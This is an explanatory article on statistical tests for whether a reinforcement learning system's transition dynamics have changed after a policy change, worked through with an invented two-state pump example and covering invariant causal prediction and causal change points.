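# Testing whether transition dynamics have stayed fixed when a policy changes

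## Background: policies, transition dynamics and statistical tests

A *policy* is a rule, possibly random, by which a system chooses actions from what it has observed. Pump controllers, robots and phone apps that remind their users to walk all follow policies. When engineers replace a policy, or the system learns a better one, the system's records change partly because it gets into different situations and acts differently in them. The records may also change because the same action in the same situation no longer has the same results. The rules by which one situation follows from another are the *transition dynamics*, and testing whether they have stayed fixed helps an analyst tell a change in the world from a change in behaviour.

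The setting comes from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a system learns to act by trial and error. The tests come from statistics and causal inference.

### The pump and its transition kernel

An invented pump has two states, "ok" and "worn". At each step a controller chooses one of two actions, "gentle" or "hard" running. An "ok" pump becomes "worn" at the next step with probability 0.05 after gentle running and 0.20 after hard running. These probabilities are entries in the pump's *transition kernel*, the conditional distribution P(s' | s, a) of the next state s' given the current state s and the action a. For each pair of state and action, the probabilities of all possible next states add up to one, so an "ok" pump stays "ok" with probability 0.95 after gentle running and 0.80 after hard running. The kernel also has entries for a worn pump, which depend on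 how quickly someone repairs it.

A policy is written similarly, as π(a | s), the probability of choosing action a in state s. A cautious policy might run an "ok" pump hard one time in ten. States, actions, a kernel and rewards that score what happens make up a *Markov decision process*, the standard model of repeated choice under uncertainty. *Deep SPI* (Delgrange, Avalos and Röpke, 2025) also includes a starting state and a discount factor, which gives later rewards less weight. Finding the best policy requires all of this, but someone who only wants to know whether the kernel has changed can leave the rewards out.

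"Markov" means that, given the current state and action, the earlier history does not help predict the next state. For example, an "ok" pump that has run hard for a year must be no more likely to wear out in the next step than a new "ok" pump. This is doubtful for a real pump, because fatigue can build up in metal that still passes inspection. Such fatigue is an example of hidden state, which affects transitions but is not recorded.

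Li, Shi and colleagues (2022), in *Testing Stationarity and Change Point Detection in Reinforcement Learning*, write the usual assumption as

S_{t+1} = F(S_t, A_t, ε_t),

where ε_t is fresh noise, independent of the past. Two claims sit in that formula. One is the Markov property, since only the current state and action enter F. The other is that F carries no time index, so the same rule holds at every step. Li and colleagues also write a weaker version with F_t in place of F, which keeps the Markov property and lets the rule drift. A pump can satisfy the weaker version every day of the year and still wear faster in December than in June.

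Their own data came from a study of medical interns in the United States. The state includes an intern's mood, step count and sleep, and the action is whether to send a text message encouraging exercise. After months of messages, interns may grow used to them or tire of them, in which case the same message sent in the same recorded state has a different effect.

Things in the world can move while the kernel stays fixed. Wibowo, Santos and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Taxonomy and Evaluation Framework for Distributional Shifts in Reinforcement Learning*, give the example of obstacles that move one cell at every step under a fixed rule. The system sees something different at each step, but the kernel is the same. If someone makes the obstacles jump at random instead, the kernel has changed.

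### Two factors in the data

Suppose the controller keeps a log, and each row holds a state, an action and the next state. The probability of a given row is

p(s, a, s') = d(s, a) × P(s' | s, a).

Here d(s, a) is the *state-action distribution*, or how often each state-action pair occurs in the data. The equation follows from the definition of conditional probability and requires no assumptions about the pump. It is useful because its factors have different sources. *A Dataset Perspective on Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2021) uses the same split, with the reward included, and points out that the kernel depends only on the environment, while the state-action distribution depends on both the policy and the environment.

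The reason for that "together" shows up when one splits the state-action distribution again, into d(s), the share of time in state s, times π(a | s). The policy sets π(a | s) directly. The share of time in each state follows from a recursion:

d(s') = Σ_s d(s) Σ_a π(a | s) P(s' | s, a).

The system is in state s' as often as it arrives there, and how often it arrives depends on both its actions and the transition kernel.

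In the pump example, suppose an old policy runs a pump in the "ok" state hard 10 percent of the time, and a new policy does so 60 percent of the time. In a separate scenario, grit in the water raises the chance of wear from 0.05 to 0.12 after gentle running and from 0.20 to 0.32 after hard running. The table gives the expected counts for 1,000 steps that start from "ok".

| | Gentle steps | Worn after gentle | Hard steps | Worn after hard | Worn in all |
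|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old policy, clean water | 900 | 45 | 100 | 20 | 65 |
| New policy, clean water | 400 | 20 | 600 | 120 | 140 |
| Old policy, gritty water | 900 | 108 | 100 | 32 | 140 |

Wear more than doubles in both of the lower rows, so a manager who watches only the last column cannot tell the effect of the new policy from that of the grit. Dividing the number of worn pumps by the number of steps, separately for gentle and hard running, distinguishes them, because the new policy leaves both rates unchanged and the grit raises both.

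Like the total, the share of time in each state cannot show whether the policy or the kernel has changed. Suppose, for this calculation, that a crew returns a worn pump to "ok" by the next step half the time. Under the old policy with clean water, the pump is then worn about 11.5 percent of the time. The share rises to about 22 percent under the new policy, and also under the old policy with gritty water. A policy change alters the state-action distribution but not the kernel, whereas a kernel change usually alters the state-action distribution too. A shift in that distribution could therefore have either cause, so a test for a kernel change has to compare next states within the same state and action. Luo, Ji and colleagues (2024) make the same point about learning algorithms in *OMPO*: correcting for state-action frequencies is enough when only the policy has changed, but when the dynamics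 differ too, the algorithm has to take the next state into account.

Changing the policy can greatly alter the data even when the world stays the same. *A Dataset Perspective on Offline Reinforcement Learning* compares logs from different policies in the same small grid game, in which a player must get past lava to reach a goal. In one run, a random player's log contained 1,842 distinct state-action pairs, while a trained player's log contained only 114.

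A *policy-induced shift* is a change in the state-action distribution that a change of policy causes while the kernel stays fixed. An *exogenous shift* is a change in the kernel that the system's own policy did not cause, such as the change caused by the grit. A policy can also change the kernel by damaging the system it acts on, as when months of hard running crack the pump's mounting. Papers differ in how they use the term "distributional shift". The tutorial *Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2020) uses it for the difference between the states a new policy leads to and the states in its training data, which is a policy-induced shift. Wibowo and colleagues use it only when one of the mechanisms that generate the data has changed, and they exclude policy-induced shifts.

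### What is at stake for a model of the world

The distinction matters most to people who rely on a model of the kernel, whether an engineer wrote it or a program learned it from logs. Reinforcement learning researchers call such a learned model a *world model*, and systems use it to simulate actions before taking them.

After a policy-induced shift, the model may still be right. If the engineer's table contains 0.05 and 0.20 and those are the true values, it is as accurate for the new policy as for the old. A learned model can be less reliable under the new policy, because the accuracy of each entry depends on how much data it was estimated from. From the old policy's log in the table above, an analyst would estimate the wear rate after gentle running from 900 steps, to within about 0.015 either way, but the rate after hard running from only 100 steps, to within about 0.08. The larger error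 hardly mattered under the old policy, which seldom ran the pump hard, but it matters more under the new policy, which runs it hard most of the time.

Delgrange and colleagues give a severe example of this. The old policy almost never takes a certain action, so one region of the environment stays nearly unvisited. Errors there add almost nothing to the model's average error, and the model assigns a reward of 20 to a state whose true reward is negative. The environment stays the same throughout, but a planner that relies on the model goes straight to that state.

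*Beyond Validation Loss* (2026) isolates how the policy that collects the data affects a world model's predictions. For each of two robot tasks, the researchers built two training sets, each with 1,000 episodes added to the same 200 expert demonstrations. In one set, the added episodes came from an early version of the robot's policy, which tried a wider range of behaviour. In the other, they came from the final, narrower version. The researchers trained the same kind of world model on each set, and the model with the broader data predicted better on both tasks, at every distance into the future that they checked. *Offline vs. Online Learning in Model-based RL* (2025) reports that world models also predicted inaccurately during operation once the system had drifted into unfamiliar states. Rising prediction error is therefore poor evidence that the world has changed, because a new policy alone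 can cause it.

After an exogenous shift, the model is wrong no matter how much data it was fitted to. In their survey *Towards Safe World Models*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) note that a good fit to past transitions is not direct evidence about conditions that have since changed. The error may be limited to certain states and actions. *JEPA-TTT* (2026), a paper on adapting world models after such a change, holds the task fixed and defines the change as a difference between the old and new kernels for at least one state-action pair. If only running the pump hard has become riskier, a controller that always runs it gently can keep its outdated model for years without harm.

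A test is useful in practice because the two kinds of change call for conflicting remedies. When only the policy has changed, old and new data describe the same kernel and can be pooled. Adding the new policy's 600 hard steps to the old 100 narrows the uncertainty about hard running from 0.08 to about 0.03. *World-Gymnast* (2026), a method for training robots inside a world model, similarly refines the model with new interactions collected by the current policy. When the kernel has changed, pooling can give a wrong estimate. Combining 900 gentle steps from before the grit with 900 from after it gives an estimated wear rate of 0.085, which was never the pump's true rate. Old data then need discarding or down-weighting, and the method of Luo and colleagues keeps a small separate store of recent transitions for this purpose.

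### The vocabulary of testing

The rates in the table are expected values, and real counts scatter around them. A statistical test is a rule for deciding when a difference is too large to attribute to this scatter.

The *null hypothesis* is the claim under test, usually that nothing has changed. For the pump, it might be that the chance of wear after a gentle step from "ok" is still 0.05. Suppose the analyst finds that 10 of the first 100 such steps under the new policy end in "worn". If the null hypothesis is true, she should expect about 5.

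The *p-value* is the probability of getting a result at least as extreme as the one observed, assuming the null hypothesis is true. Here it is the chance of 10 or more worn pumps in 100 steps at a rate of 0.05, which is 0.028. She can treat the steps as independent draws because of the Markov property and the fixed kernel. The p-value is not the probability that the null hypothesis is true, which also depends on how common such changes are among pumps.

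A common rule is to reject the null hypothesis when the p-value is at most 0.05. With 100 steps, we therefore reject at 10 or more worn pumps, because 9 gives a p-value of 0.063. A *Type I error* is rejecting a null hypothesis that is true, which here is a false alarm about the pump. The probability of a Type I error under this rule is 0.028, rather than exactly 0.05, because the count must be a whole number.

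That guarantee holds only for the hypothesis the analyst tested. If she had ignored the actions and tested whether the rate of wear from "ok" was still 65 in 1,000, she would almost certainly have rejected that hypothesis because of the policy change, even though the kernel had not changed. As a test of the kernel, that procedure has a Type I error rate close to 1.

*Power* is the probability that a test rejects the null hypothesis when a particular alternative is true. If the true rate after gentle running has risen to 0.20, the rule above rejects more than 99 times in 100. If it has risen only to 0.10, the power is about 0.55, so the analyst will miss a doubling of the wear rate nearly half the time. Failure to reject may therefore mean that the kernel is unchanged or that 100 steps were too few to detect a change.

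Two variables X and Y are *conditionally independent* given Z if learning Y does not change the probabilities of X for someone who already knows Z, so that P(X | Y, Z) = P(X | Z). Among all pump steps that start from "ok", knowing the policy helps predict wear, because the wear rate is 0.065 under one policy and 0.14 under the other. Once the action is also known, the policy adds no information, because the rate is 0.05 for gentle steps and 0.20 for hard steps under both policies. In clean water, then, the next state depends on the policy overall but is independent of it given the state and action. A test of fixed dynamics takes this conditional independence as its null hypothesis.

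## The hypothesis of invariant dynamics

Suppose each row of the log has one more entry, the *regime label* E, which marks the part of the data that the row comes from. E might be "before" or "after" a certain date, or the number of the policy version that was running. The *invariance hypothesis* is that the next state S' is independent of E given the current state S and the action A, or in symbols

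S' ⊥ E | (S, A).

The pump in clean water satisfies this hypothesis when E marks the old and new policies.

### The same hypothesis as equal kernels

Let P_e(s' | s, a) be the kernel in regime e. In the pooled data, the probability of a next state is a weighted average over the regimes,

P(s' | s, a) = Σ_e P(e | s, a) × P_e(s' | s, a),

where P(e | s, a) is the share of that pair's rows that come from regime e. If S' is independent of E given the pair, every regime with a positive share has the pooled probability, so the regimes' kernels agree. Conversely, if the kernels agree, their average is the same number again, and E carries no information about S'. With two regimes, the hypothesis is therefore that

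P_1(s' | s, a) = P_2(s' | s, a)

for every next state and every state-action pair that both regimes visit.

Dawid and Constantinou (2013), in *A Formal Treatment of Sequential Ignorability*, use nearly the same condition for sequences of medical treatments and call it *simple stability*. Each new observation must be independent of the regime given all earlier observations and actions. (In a Markov process, the current state and action can replace that history.) They require this only between the existing data and one new treatment strategy at a time, whereas *Identifying the consequences of dynamic treatment strategies* (2010) had required the same law under all regimes. The weaker condition can hold when the stronger one fails. Suppose the old controller never ran a worn pump hard, and two newer versions do so with different results. The dynamics under each new version match those under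 the old one wherever the two can be compared, but they differ between the new versions.

A technical objection is that E is not a random variable, because engineers pick the changeover date. *Distance and Kernel-Based Measures for Global and Local Two-Sample Conditional Distribution Testing* (2022) argues that testing independence from a fixed label does not seem sensible. Dawid and Constantinou solve the problem of definition by treating the label as a parameter and defining independence to mean that the same conditional law holds in every regime. For the tests themselves, Lee, Cha and Kim (2024), in *General Frameworks for Conditional Two-Sample Testing*, set aside a few rows and draw the two group sizes at random, after which any conditional independence test keeps its large-sample error rates.

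Whether the hypothesis holds also depends on how coarse E is. Suppose pumps wear faster every December than every June, and each regime covers a full year with the same mix of actions in every month. The two regimes then have equal wear rates, so the invariance hypothesis holds for this E even though the kernel drifts all year. Li and colleagues assume stationarity, with one function F for every step, which rules out that drift.

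### Why a new policy should leave the kernel alone

A policy affects the next state only through the action it selects. Once a pump is running hard, for example, its bearings wear at a rate that depends on factors such as load and lubrication, not on which policy led to hard running. *Decision-theoretic foundations for statistical causality* (2020) describes the medical counterpart, the assumption that the response to a given treatment has the same distribution whether an experimenter imposes the treatment or patients receive it in the ordinary course of care. The paper acknowledges that this assumption is often hard to justify. Doctors may, for instance, give the treatment mostly to sicker patients.

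In *A Graphical Approach to State Variable Selection in Off-policy Learning*, Andersen and Zhao (2025) split the textbook assumption about Markov decision processes into two claims, that the transition kernel does not depend on the policy and that it does not depend on time. They consider the first natural, because a policy does not intervene directly on the state, and regard the second as the real assumption. When engineers replace a controller on 1 March, E marks both a change of policy and a change of date, but the causal argument covers only the change of policy. The dynamics may still have changed, for example because grit entered the water that week or because months of hard running cracked the mounting.

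### Equal marginal and joint distributions

Simpler tests that compare the *marginal* distributions of S' (how often each next state occurs, regardless of the state and action before it) or the *joint* distributions of whole rows (S, A, S') do not test the kernel, as the pump example shows. Every step in the pump's table starts from "ok".

| | Share of hard running | Wear after gentle | Wear after hard | Wear overall |
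|---|---|---|---|---|
| False alarm, before | 20% | 0.05 | 0.20 | 0.08 |
| False alarm, after | 80% | 0.05 | 0.20 | 0.17 |
| Masked change, before | 80% | 0.05 | 0.20 | 0.17 |
| Masked change, after | 20% | 0.15 | 0.25 | 0.17 |

In the false alarm, only the policy changes, but the overall rate of wear rises from 0.8 × 0.05 + 0.2 × 0.20 = 0.08 to 0.2 × 0.05 + 0.8 × 0.20 = 0.17. With 1,000 steps in each regime, the expected number of worn pumps is about 80 before the change and 170 after. At those counts, a standard comparison of two proportions gives a p-value of about one in a billion, and collecting more data would make the false alarm more certain.

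In the masked change, the pump has become more fragile. Wear after gentle running has tripled, but the new policy runs the pump hard so much less often that the overall rate stays at 0.8 × 0.15 + 0.2 × 0.25 = 0.17. A marginal test rejects here no more often than its Type I error rate, however long the log. Comparing only the gentle steps before and after reveals the change. The expected counts are 10 worn in 200 steps before and 120 in 800 after, which would give a p-value of about 0.0002. If the new policy ran the pump hard only 10 percent of the time, the overall rate would fall to 0.16 even though both risks rose, a reversal known as Simpson's paradox.

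Equality of the joint distributions is too strong a hypothesis, because it requires equal state-action distributions as well as equal kernels. A joint test therefore tends to reject after any substantial policy change. One can work out how much of the difference is due to the policy with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one distribution is from another that equals zero when they are the same. Budhathoki, Janzing and colleagues (2021), in *Why did the distribution change?*, use the fact that this divergence splits into one term for each mechanism that generates the data. For a log of transitions, the split is

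D(new rows ‖ old rows) = D(d_new ‖ d_old) + Σ_{s,a} d_new(s, a) × D(P_new(· | s, a) ‖ P_old(· | s, a)).

In the false alarm, the terms are 0.832 and 0. In the masked change, they are 0.832 and 0.058, so about 94 percent of the total comes from the policy. The total barely differs between a pump that has changed and one that has not.

The kernel term also depends on the policy, because it uses the new state-action frequencies as weights. If it used the old frequencies, the same change in the pump would measure 0.020 instead of 0.058. Budhathoki and colleagues acknowledge this dependence and think it is hard or impossible to avoid.

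### Testing each mechanism given its causes

The invariance hypothesis is a special case of what a more general method tests. Budhathoki and colleagues start from a causal graph, in which each variable has arrows from its direct causes, or *parents*. They assume that each variable's distribution given its parents is a separate mechanism, which can change without affecting the others. To find which mechanisms have changed, they stack two samples and add a column with +1 for rows from one sample and −1 for rows from the other. They then test whether each variable is independent of that column given its parents. In the pump's log, the parents of S' are S and A, so the test for S' is a test of the invariance hypothesis. The parent of A is S, so a test of A ⊥ E | S detects a change of policy.

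The hypothesis conditions effects on their causes, and this direction matters. In the false alarm, the share of newly worn pumps that had been running hard rises from 50 percent to 94 percent while the kernel stays fixed, so the distribution of the action given the next state is not invariant.

The paper applies its method to 30,718 records from the 1994 US census, comparing men with women. The income distributions clearly differed, with a p-value around 10⁻²³⁴. The method attributed almost all of the difference in mean income to the mechanism for occupation given education, and close to none to the mechanism for income given education and occupation. This result depends on a graph with only three variables, whose arrows the authors oriented from their own knowledge of the subject, but it shows how a very large marginal difference can arise with little contribution from the final mechanism,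 the one for income.

When the state has several components, the kernel can split into several mechanisms. In *Factored Adaptation for Non-stationary Reinforcement Learning*, Feng, Huang and colleagues (2022) give each component of the next state its own parents and add unobserved "change factors" as further parents of some components. They prove that, under standard assumptions about the graph, one can identify from data which components the change factors affect. For a pump with recorded temperature and wear, an analyst could then find that the law for temperature has changed but the law for wear has not.

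### Covariate shift and concept shift

In machine learning, changes in the two factors of the log have standard names. When predicting an output Y from an input X, *covariate shift* means that the distribution of X changes while P(Y | X) stays fixed, and *concept shift*, or concept drift, means that P(Y | X) changes. If X is the state-action pair and Y is the next state, a policy-induced shift is a covariate shift, and a change of kernel is a concept shift, usually accompanied by a covariate shift. The textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) calls covariate shift the natural assumption when X causes Y, as in the pump example.

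The labels depend on what X includes. If X is the state alone, the false alarm above becomes a concept shift, because the chance of wear for an "ok" pump rises from 0.08 to 0.17. A related ambiguity arises in an example from *The Distribution Shift Problem in Transportation Networks using Reinforcement Learning and AI* (2025), a paper on traffic signals. When traffic patterns change, the same number of vehicles in each lane can be followed by very different traffic over the next few minutes, and the paper classes this as concept shift. The physics of the junction may not have changed, and the difference may come from cars that have not yet reached the sensors.

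The invariance hypothesis is the covariate shift assumption applied to transitions, so methods for checking that assumption also apply here. In *Context-Aware Drift Detection*, Cobb and Van Looveren (2022) let the user of a monitoring system name a context that may vary freely. In their example, which uses wildlife photographs, the context is the time of day. A batch taken at night that contains only wolves and owls should not raise an alarm, but owls in a daytime batch should. If the context is the state and action, and the monitored quantity is the next state, their null hypothesis is the invariance hypothesis restricted to the state-action pairs that occur in the new data.

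### Changes in dynamics, observation and implementation

A real log may contain a sensor's reading instead of the state, and a command instead of what the machine did. The taxonomy of Wibowo and colleagues allows for this by adding an observation o and a reward r to each step:

p(s, o, a, s', r) = p(s) × p(o | s) × p(a | s, o) × p(s' | s, a) × p(r | s, a, s').

Each factor can shift separately, where p(s) covers only the state at the start of an episode. A change in p(s' | s, a) is a shift in the dynamics. A change in p(o | s), such as one caused by recalibrating a sensor, is a shift in the observation mechanism. A shift in *policy implementation* means that the same learned policy produces different actions, for example because engineers rounded its numbers to fit a cheaper chip.

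An analyst who sees only the log can confuse these. Suppose a new sensor misses a quarter of newly worn pumps. Among pumps that start a step fresh from an overhaul, the recorded rate of wear after hard running drops from 0.20 to 0.15. Given enough data, a test on the recorded states will reject invariance, although the pump itself is unchanged. Or suppose a sticking valve turns one "gentle" command in ten into hard running. If the log records commands, wear after "gentle" rises to 0.9 × 0.05 + 0.1 × 0.20 = 0.065, which looks like a new kernel. If it records the actual running, both rates stay the same and only the action frequencies change. Wibowo and colleagues likewise class noise added to a robot's actions as a change in dynamics, since their a denotes the action before the noise.

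Changes can also cancel in the observations. In another of their examples, a robot starts on the left with probability 0.7 and its camera shows the correct side. Later, it starts on the left with probability 0.3 and the camera image is mirrored. The robot sees "left" 70 percent of the time in both periods, so the change may not be visible until the robot moves and the image shifts the wrong way. The authors leave open how to identify the source of an unknown shift from data.

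Exogenous state variables can fluctuate constantly without any exogenous shift, because the transition kernel stays fixed. *Discovering and Removing Exogenous State Variables and Rewards for Reinforcement Learning* (2018) uses the term *exogenous state variables* for parts of the state that evolve regardless of the action, and *Exploiting Exogenous Structure for Sample-Efficient Reinforcement Learning* (2024) similarly describes exogenous states that affect the system but are unaffected by the agent's actions. Customer demand in a warehouse and the weather around a pump are examples.

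### What the hypothesis takes for granted

We can interpret a rejection as a change in the dynamics only if three premises hold. One is that the log records all the relevant state, including everything the policy acted on. This premise fails if an operator listens to the pump and runs it hard only when it sounds healthy, but the log doesn't record the sound. Hard running would then look safer under the operator than under an automatic controller. For this reason, Dawid and Constantinou regard simple stability as a very strong assumption. They accept it when the actions in the existing data were random, or when the decision-maker used only recorded information. A controller whose only inputs are the logged states meets the second condition by design, though hidden state can still affect the results in other ways.

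E must also not depend on S'. If software switches to a new policy version as soon as a pump becomes worn, and labels the row with the version number only after the switch, every transition from "ok" to "worn" under the old version carries the new version's label. Pumps then appear never to become worn under the old version. An analyst who draws the line between "before" and "after" just ahead of a cluster of failures creates a similar problem. Cobb and Van Looveren exclude such cases by assuming that the label comes first, then the context, then the outcome.

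The remaining premise, overlap, requires the regimes to have some state-action pairs in common. If the old policy never ran a pump hard, we cannot tell from its log whether running the pump hard has become riskier.

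## Invariant causal prediction

To test the invariance hypothesis, an analyst has to know what the next state depends on. *Invariant causal prediction* uses the same kind of test without that knowledge, to find which variables directly affect a target Y. The analyst starts with a list of candidate variables and data from several regimes. Peters, Bühlmann and Meinshausen (2015) introduced the method in *Causal inference using invariant prediction*, where they call the regimes *environments*. The method relies on the fact that the distribution of Y given all its direct causes, or parents, stays the same when other parts of the system change but the mechanism of Y does not. If the analyst conditions on the wrong variables, the distribution often differs between regimes, which shows that the choice was wrong. The analyst doesn't need to know what changed between regimes, as long as the mechanism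 of Y stayed the same.

### Searching for the parents

The method has three steps.

1. For each subset C of the candidates, including the empty set, test whether Y is independent of the regime label E given the variables in C. The test should have a Type I error rate of at most α.
2. Accept every subset that the test does not reject.
3. Report the variables that all the accepted subsets have in common.

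We can reuse the pump from the false-alarm example, where the share of hard running rises from 20 to 80 percent and the kernel stays fixed. Every step starts from "ok", and the target is whether the pump is worn at the next step. The candidate predictors are the action and a vibration alarm, which sounds at the end of the step with probability 0.9 if the pump is worn and 0.1 if it is not. The analyst does not know that the alarm is an effect of wear.

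| Candidate set | Probability compared | Old policy | New policy | Invariant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Empty | Wear | 0.08 | 0.17 | No |
| Alarm | Wear, given an alarm | 0.44 | 0.65 | No |
| Action | Wear after gentle, after hard | 0.05, 0.20 | 0.05, 0.20 | Yes |
| Action and alarm | Wear after gentle, after hard, given an alarm | 0.32, 0.69 | 0.32, 0.69 | Yes |

With enough data, the tests reject the first two sets and accept the others. The accepted sets share only the action, so the method reports the action and leaves out the alarm, even though the alarm predicts wear well.

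### The coverage guarantee

Let C* be the true set of parents and Ĉ the reported set. If the test accepts C*, then C* is one of the sets in the intersection. An intersection lies within each of its members, so Ĉ lies within C*. The method can therefore report a false cause only if the test rejects C*. The null hypothesis for C* is true, so this happens with probability at most α:

P(Ĉ ⊆ C*) ≥ P(the test accepts C*) ≥ 1 − α.

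α needs no correction for the number of tests, even if there are thousands, because the guarantee can fail only if the test rejects C*. Wrongly accepting another set can only shrink the answer. Peters and colleagues also obtain a confidence interval for the strength of each effect by taking the union of the intervals from all accepted sets. These intervals hold with probability at least 1 − 2α, since the test may reject C* or the interval computed from C* may miss the true effect.

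The guarantee doesn't cover how many of the target's parents the method finds. In a linear Gaussian system, the method can provably find all of them if, for each variable other than the target, at least one regime has a suitable intervention on that variable alone. Running time also limits the method, because it tests every subset of the candidate variables, and 20 candidates have more than a million subsets.

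### What an empty answer can mean

If the test accepts the empty set, the intersection is empty whatever else passes. This happens when the regimes are too similar. If the share of hard running had risen only from 20 to 21 percent, the overall wear rate would have moved from 0.080 to 0.0815, a change too small to detect in most logs. It can also happen when effects cancel. In one example in Peters and colleagues, Y is the sum of X₂, X₃ and noise, and X₃ equals −X₂ plus separate noise, so fixing X₂ at zero leaves the distribution of Y unchanged.

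The answer is also empty when no variable is in every accepted set, which can happen when candidates are close substitutes. Heinze-Deml, Peters and Meinshausen (2017), in *Invariant Causal Prediction for Nonlinear Models*, found this in United Nations data on fertility rates, using six continents as regimes and nine candidate causes. At α = 0.1, their test accepted three sets. One contained only the mortality rate of children under five, and the other two contained infant mortality together with variables such as imports or education spending. No variable was in all three, but each set contained at least one of the two mortality rates. The coverage argument then gives 90 percent confidence that at least one of those rates is a direct cause, but it doesn't identify which. They call a smallest collection with this property a *defining set*. The conclusion assumes that the data include every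 important cause of fertility, which they concede is debatable.

Finally, the test may reject every set, meaning that no choice of predictors makes the target's behaviour stable. By convention the answer is again empty. Something may have acted on the target's own mechanism, a cause may be missing from the data, or the test may rest on a wrong statistical model. The analysis has then failed to identify causes, though someone monitoring a pump may have detected the change they were looking for.

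### Linear and nonlinear tests

The original tests assume that Y = μ + X_C β + ε, with the same intercept μ, coefficients β and normally distributed noise ε in every regime. Y could be the depth of wear in a pump's bearing, for example, and X_C its load and speed. For each regime e, the analyst fits the regression to all the other regimes, predicts the target in e and collects the prediction errors in a vector D. If the set is invariant, then

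Dᵀ Σ⁻¹ D / (n_e σ̂²) follows an F distribution with n_e and n_₋e − |C| − 1 degrees of freedom.

Here n_e and n_₋e are the numbers of rows inside and outside regime e, |C| is the number of predictors, and σ̂² is the noise variance estimated outside e. The matrix Σ accounts for the noise in the new rows and the error in the fitted coefficients. This is the *Chow test*, which economists use to detect breaks in a regression. The analyst rejects the set if the p-value for any regime falls below α divided by the number of regimes.

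A faster version fits one regression to the pooled data and compares the mean and variance of the residuals across regimes, but it can miss large changes. *Convex Mixed-Integer Programming for Invariant Predictions from Multi-Environment Data* (Zhang, Mazumder and Taeb, 2026) gives an example in which the slope of Y on a predictor is 0.2 in one regime and 0.8 in the other. With equal amounts of data, the pooled slope is 0.5, and the residuals have exactly the same distribution in both regimes.

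The faster version can also raise false alarms when the outcome is yes or no, as it is for the pump. The variance of wear is 0.05 × 0.95 = 0.0475 after gentle running and 0.20 × 0.80 = 0.16 after hard running. When the share of hard running rises from 20 to 80 percent, the average residual variance rises from 0.070 to 0.1375. A test for equal variances will then reject the action as an invariant set, even though the kernel has not changed.

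Curved relationships cause similar trouble for any linear test. Suppose wear equals the square of the load, and the loads are spread evenly around 1 under the old policy and around 3 under the new one. The best-fitting straight lines then have slopes of 2 and 6, although the same law produced all the data. Heinze-Deml and colleagues show that curvature can also mislead the search for causes. In one of their examples, the linear method selects an indirect cause instead of the true parents, and in another it selects an effect of the target.

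They therefore compared six families of nonlinear tests. The one that most consistently did well fits a flexible regression to the pooled data and compares the location and spread of the residuals across regimes. It assumes that the spread doesn't depend on the predictors, so it would have the same problem with the pump's yes-or-no outcome. Another family checks whether adding the regime label improves predictions of Y. Such a test can't detect a change that makes wear more erratic but leaves its average for each load the same.

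In the paper's simulations, all the families kept the rate of false causes close to or below 5 percent, but they often missed true ones. The similarity between the reported and true sets of causes averaged about 0.4 on a scale from 0 to 1, and was only about 0.1 at best for a target with three parents. The fertility data gave more encouraging evidence that invariant models carry over to new regimes. The paper left out one continent at a time and predicted how fertility in its countries had changed between 1973 and 2008. Intervals designed to contain the true change at least 80 percent of the time contained it 88 percent of the time. Intervals from a random forest, a standard prediction method, contained it 61 percent of the time using all nine variables.

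### Data without regime labels

A log often has no natural division into regimes. Pfister, Bühlmann and Peters (2018) warn in *Invariant Causal Prediction for Sequential Data* that estimating the division first, by clustering the rows or looking for change points, and then applying the original method can reduce power or invalidate the coverage guarantee. For example, the target may influence the estimated labels, so that E depends on Y even if the mechanism is stable.

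They instead define a set C as invariant if the same linear equation holds at every time t,

Y_t = μ + X_t β + ε_t,

where X_t contains the variables in C, and the ε_t are independent normal draws with constant variance σ². The predictors may drift, jump or depend on their own past.

The test simulates the residuals expected under this hypothesis. The analyst first regresses Y on the predictors over the whole series. If the hypothesis is true, the regression removes the systematic part and leaves residuals σ(I − P)z, where P is a matrix that depends only on the predictors and z is a vector of standard normal draws. Dividing the residuals by their overall length cancels σ. The analyst then draws many vectors z, computes the scaled residuals for each, and records how much they differ between stretches of time. The p-value is approximately the share of simulated series whose scaled residuals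 differ between stretches at least as much as those of the real series. Because each simulated series goes through the same search as the real one, the analyst can compare many overlapping stretches without inflating the Type I error rate.

The choice of statistic affects power. The Chow test checks the coefficients and the noise variance together. Pfister and colleagues prove that this makes it slower than necessary to detect changes in the coefficients as data accumulate. They recommend testing the coefficients and the variance separately, each at level α/2.

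They apply the method to monetary policy, with a macroeconomic indicator as the target. They aim to find effects that occur within a single time step, which methods based on the order of events usually cannot identify. The economy must be unstable for this to work, because a stationary series would contain no disturbances that could separate causes from other predictors. The recorded variables must also include every route by which a policy could affect the indicator, and economists can seldom be sure that they do.

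In transition logs, the current state is the previous value of the target, so noise at one step affects the predictors at the next. The simulation treats the predictors as unaffected by the noise, so its p-values are only approximate for these logs.

### Testing the mechanism instead of the set

Peters and colleagues assume that the mechanism is invariant, so they treat a rejection as evidence that the candidate set is wrong. Someone monitoring a transition kernel instead assumes that the state and action are the right set, and treats a rejection as evidence that the mechanism has changed. This requires one test rather than one for every subset, and the Type I error rate is still at most α if the test is valid. But the test is the same in both uses, so a rejection cannot show which assumption has failed.

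The reversal makes false rejections much more harmful. In a search for causes, if a test rejects the true parents along with everything else, the answer is empty, which counts as correct because it contains no false causes. Heinze-Deml and colleagues acknowledge that such mistakes may partly explain the low error rates in their simulations. For one target, the search was less successful with a sample size of 5,000 than with 2,000. They attribute this to small biases in the fitted regressions, which became statistically significant in the larger samples and led the tests to reject the true parent. A monitor using the same test would raise more false alarms as its log grew. Error rates from studies of causal search are therefore weak evidence of how a test will perform in monitoring.

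### Causal change points

Huang, Peters and Pfister (2024), in *Causal Change Point Detection and Localization*, also look for changes in the mechanism of a variable Y, but without assuming that its parents are known. They define a *regression change point* as a time when the linear regression of Y on all the recorded variables changes, either in its coefficients or in the distribution of its residuals. At a *causal change point*, the regression of Y on every subset of these variables changes, so no set of predictors remains invariant.

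For example, suppose a technician makes the pump's vibration alarm more sensitive, so that it sounds for 30 percent of unworn pumps instead of 10 percent, while the policy stays the same. The wear rates given the action alone are still 0.05 and 0.20, so the action remains an invariant set. But the probability of wear after a gentle step with an alarm falls from 0.32 to 0.14, so a regression on both the action and the alarm changes. This is a regression change point but not a causal one, and an analyst who uses every column in the log might wrongly conclude that the pump has changed.

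They test every subset at level α and conclude that a stretch of data contains a causal change point only if all the tests reject. As in the earlier coverage argument, if some subset is invariant, a false alarm requires its test to reject, which has probability at most α. To locate the changes, they either test candidate times or minimise a loss function that works with existing change-point algorithms. They evaluate both approaches on simulated data.

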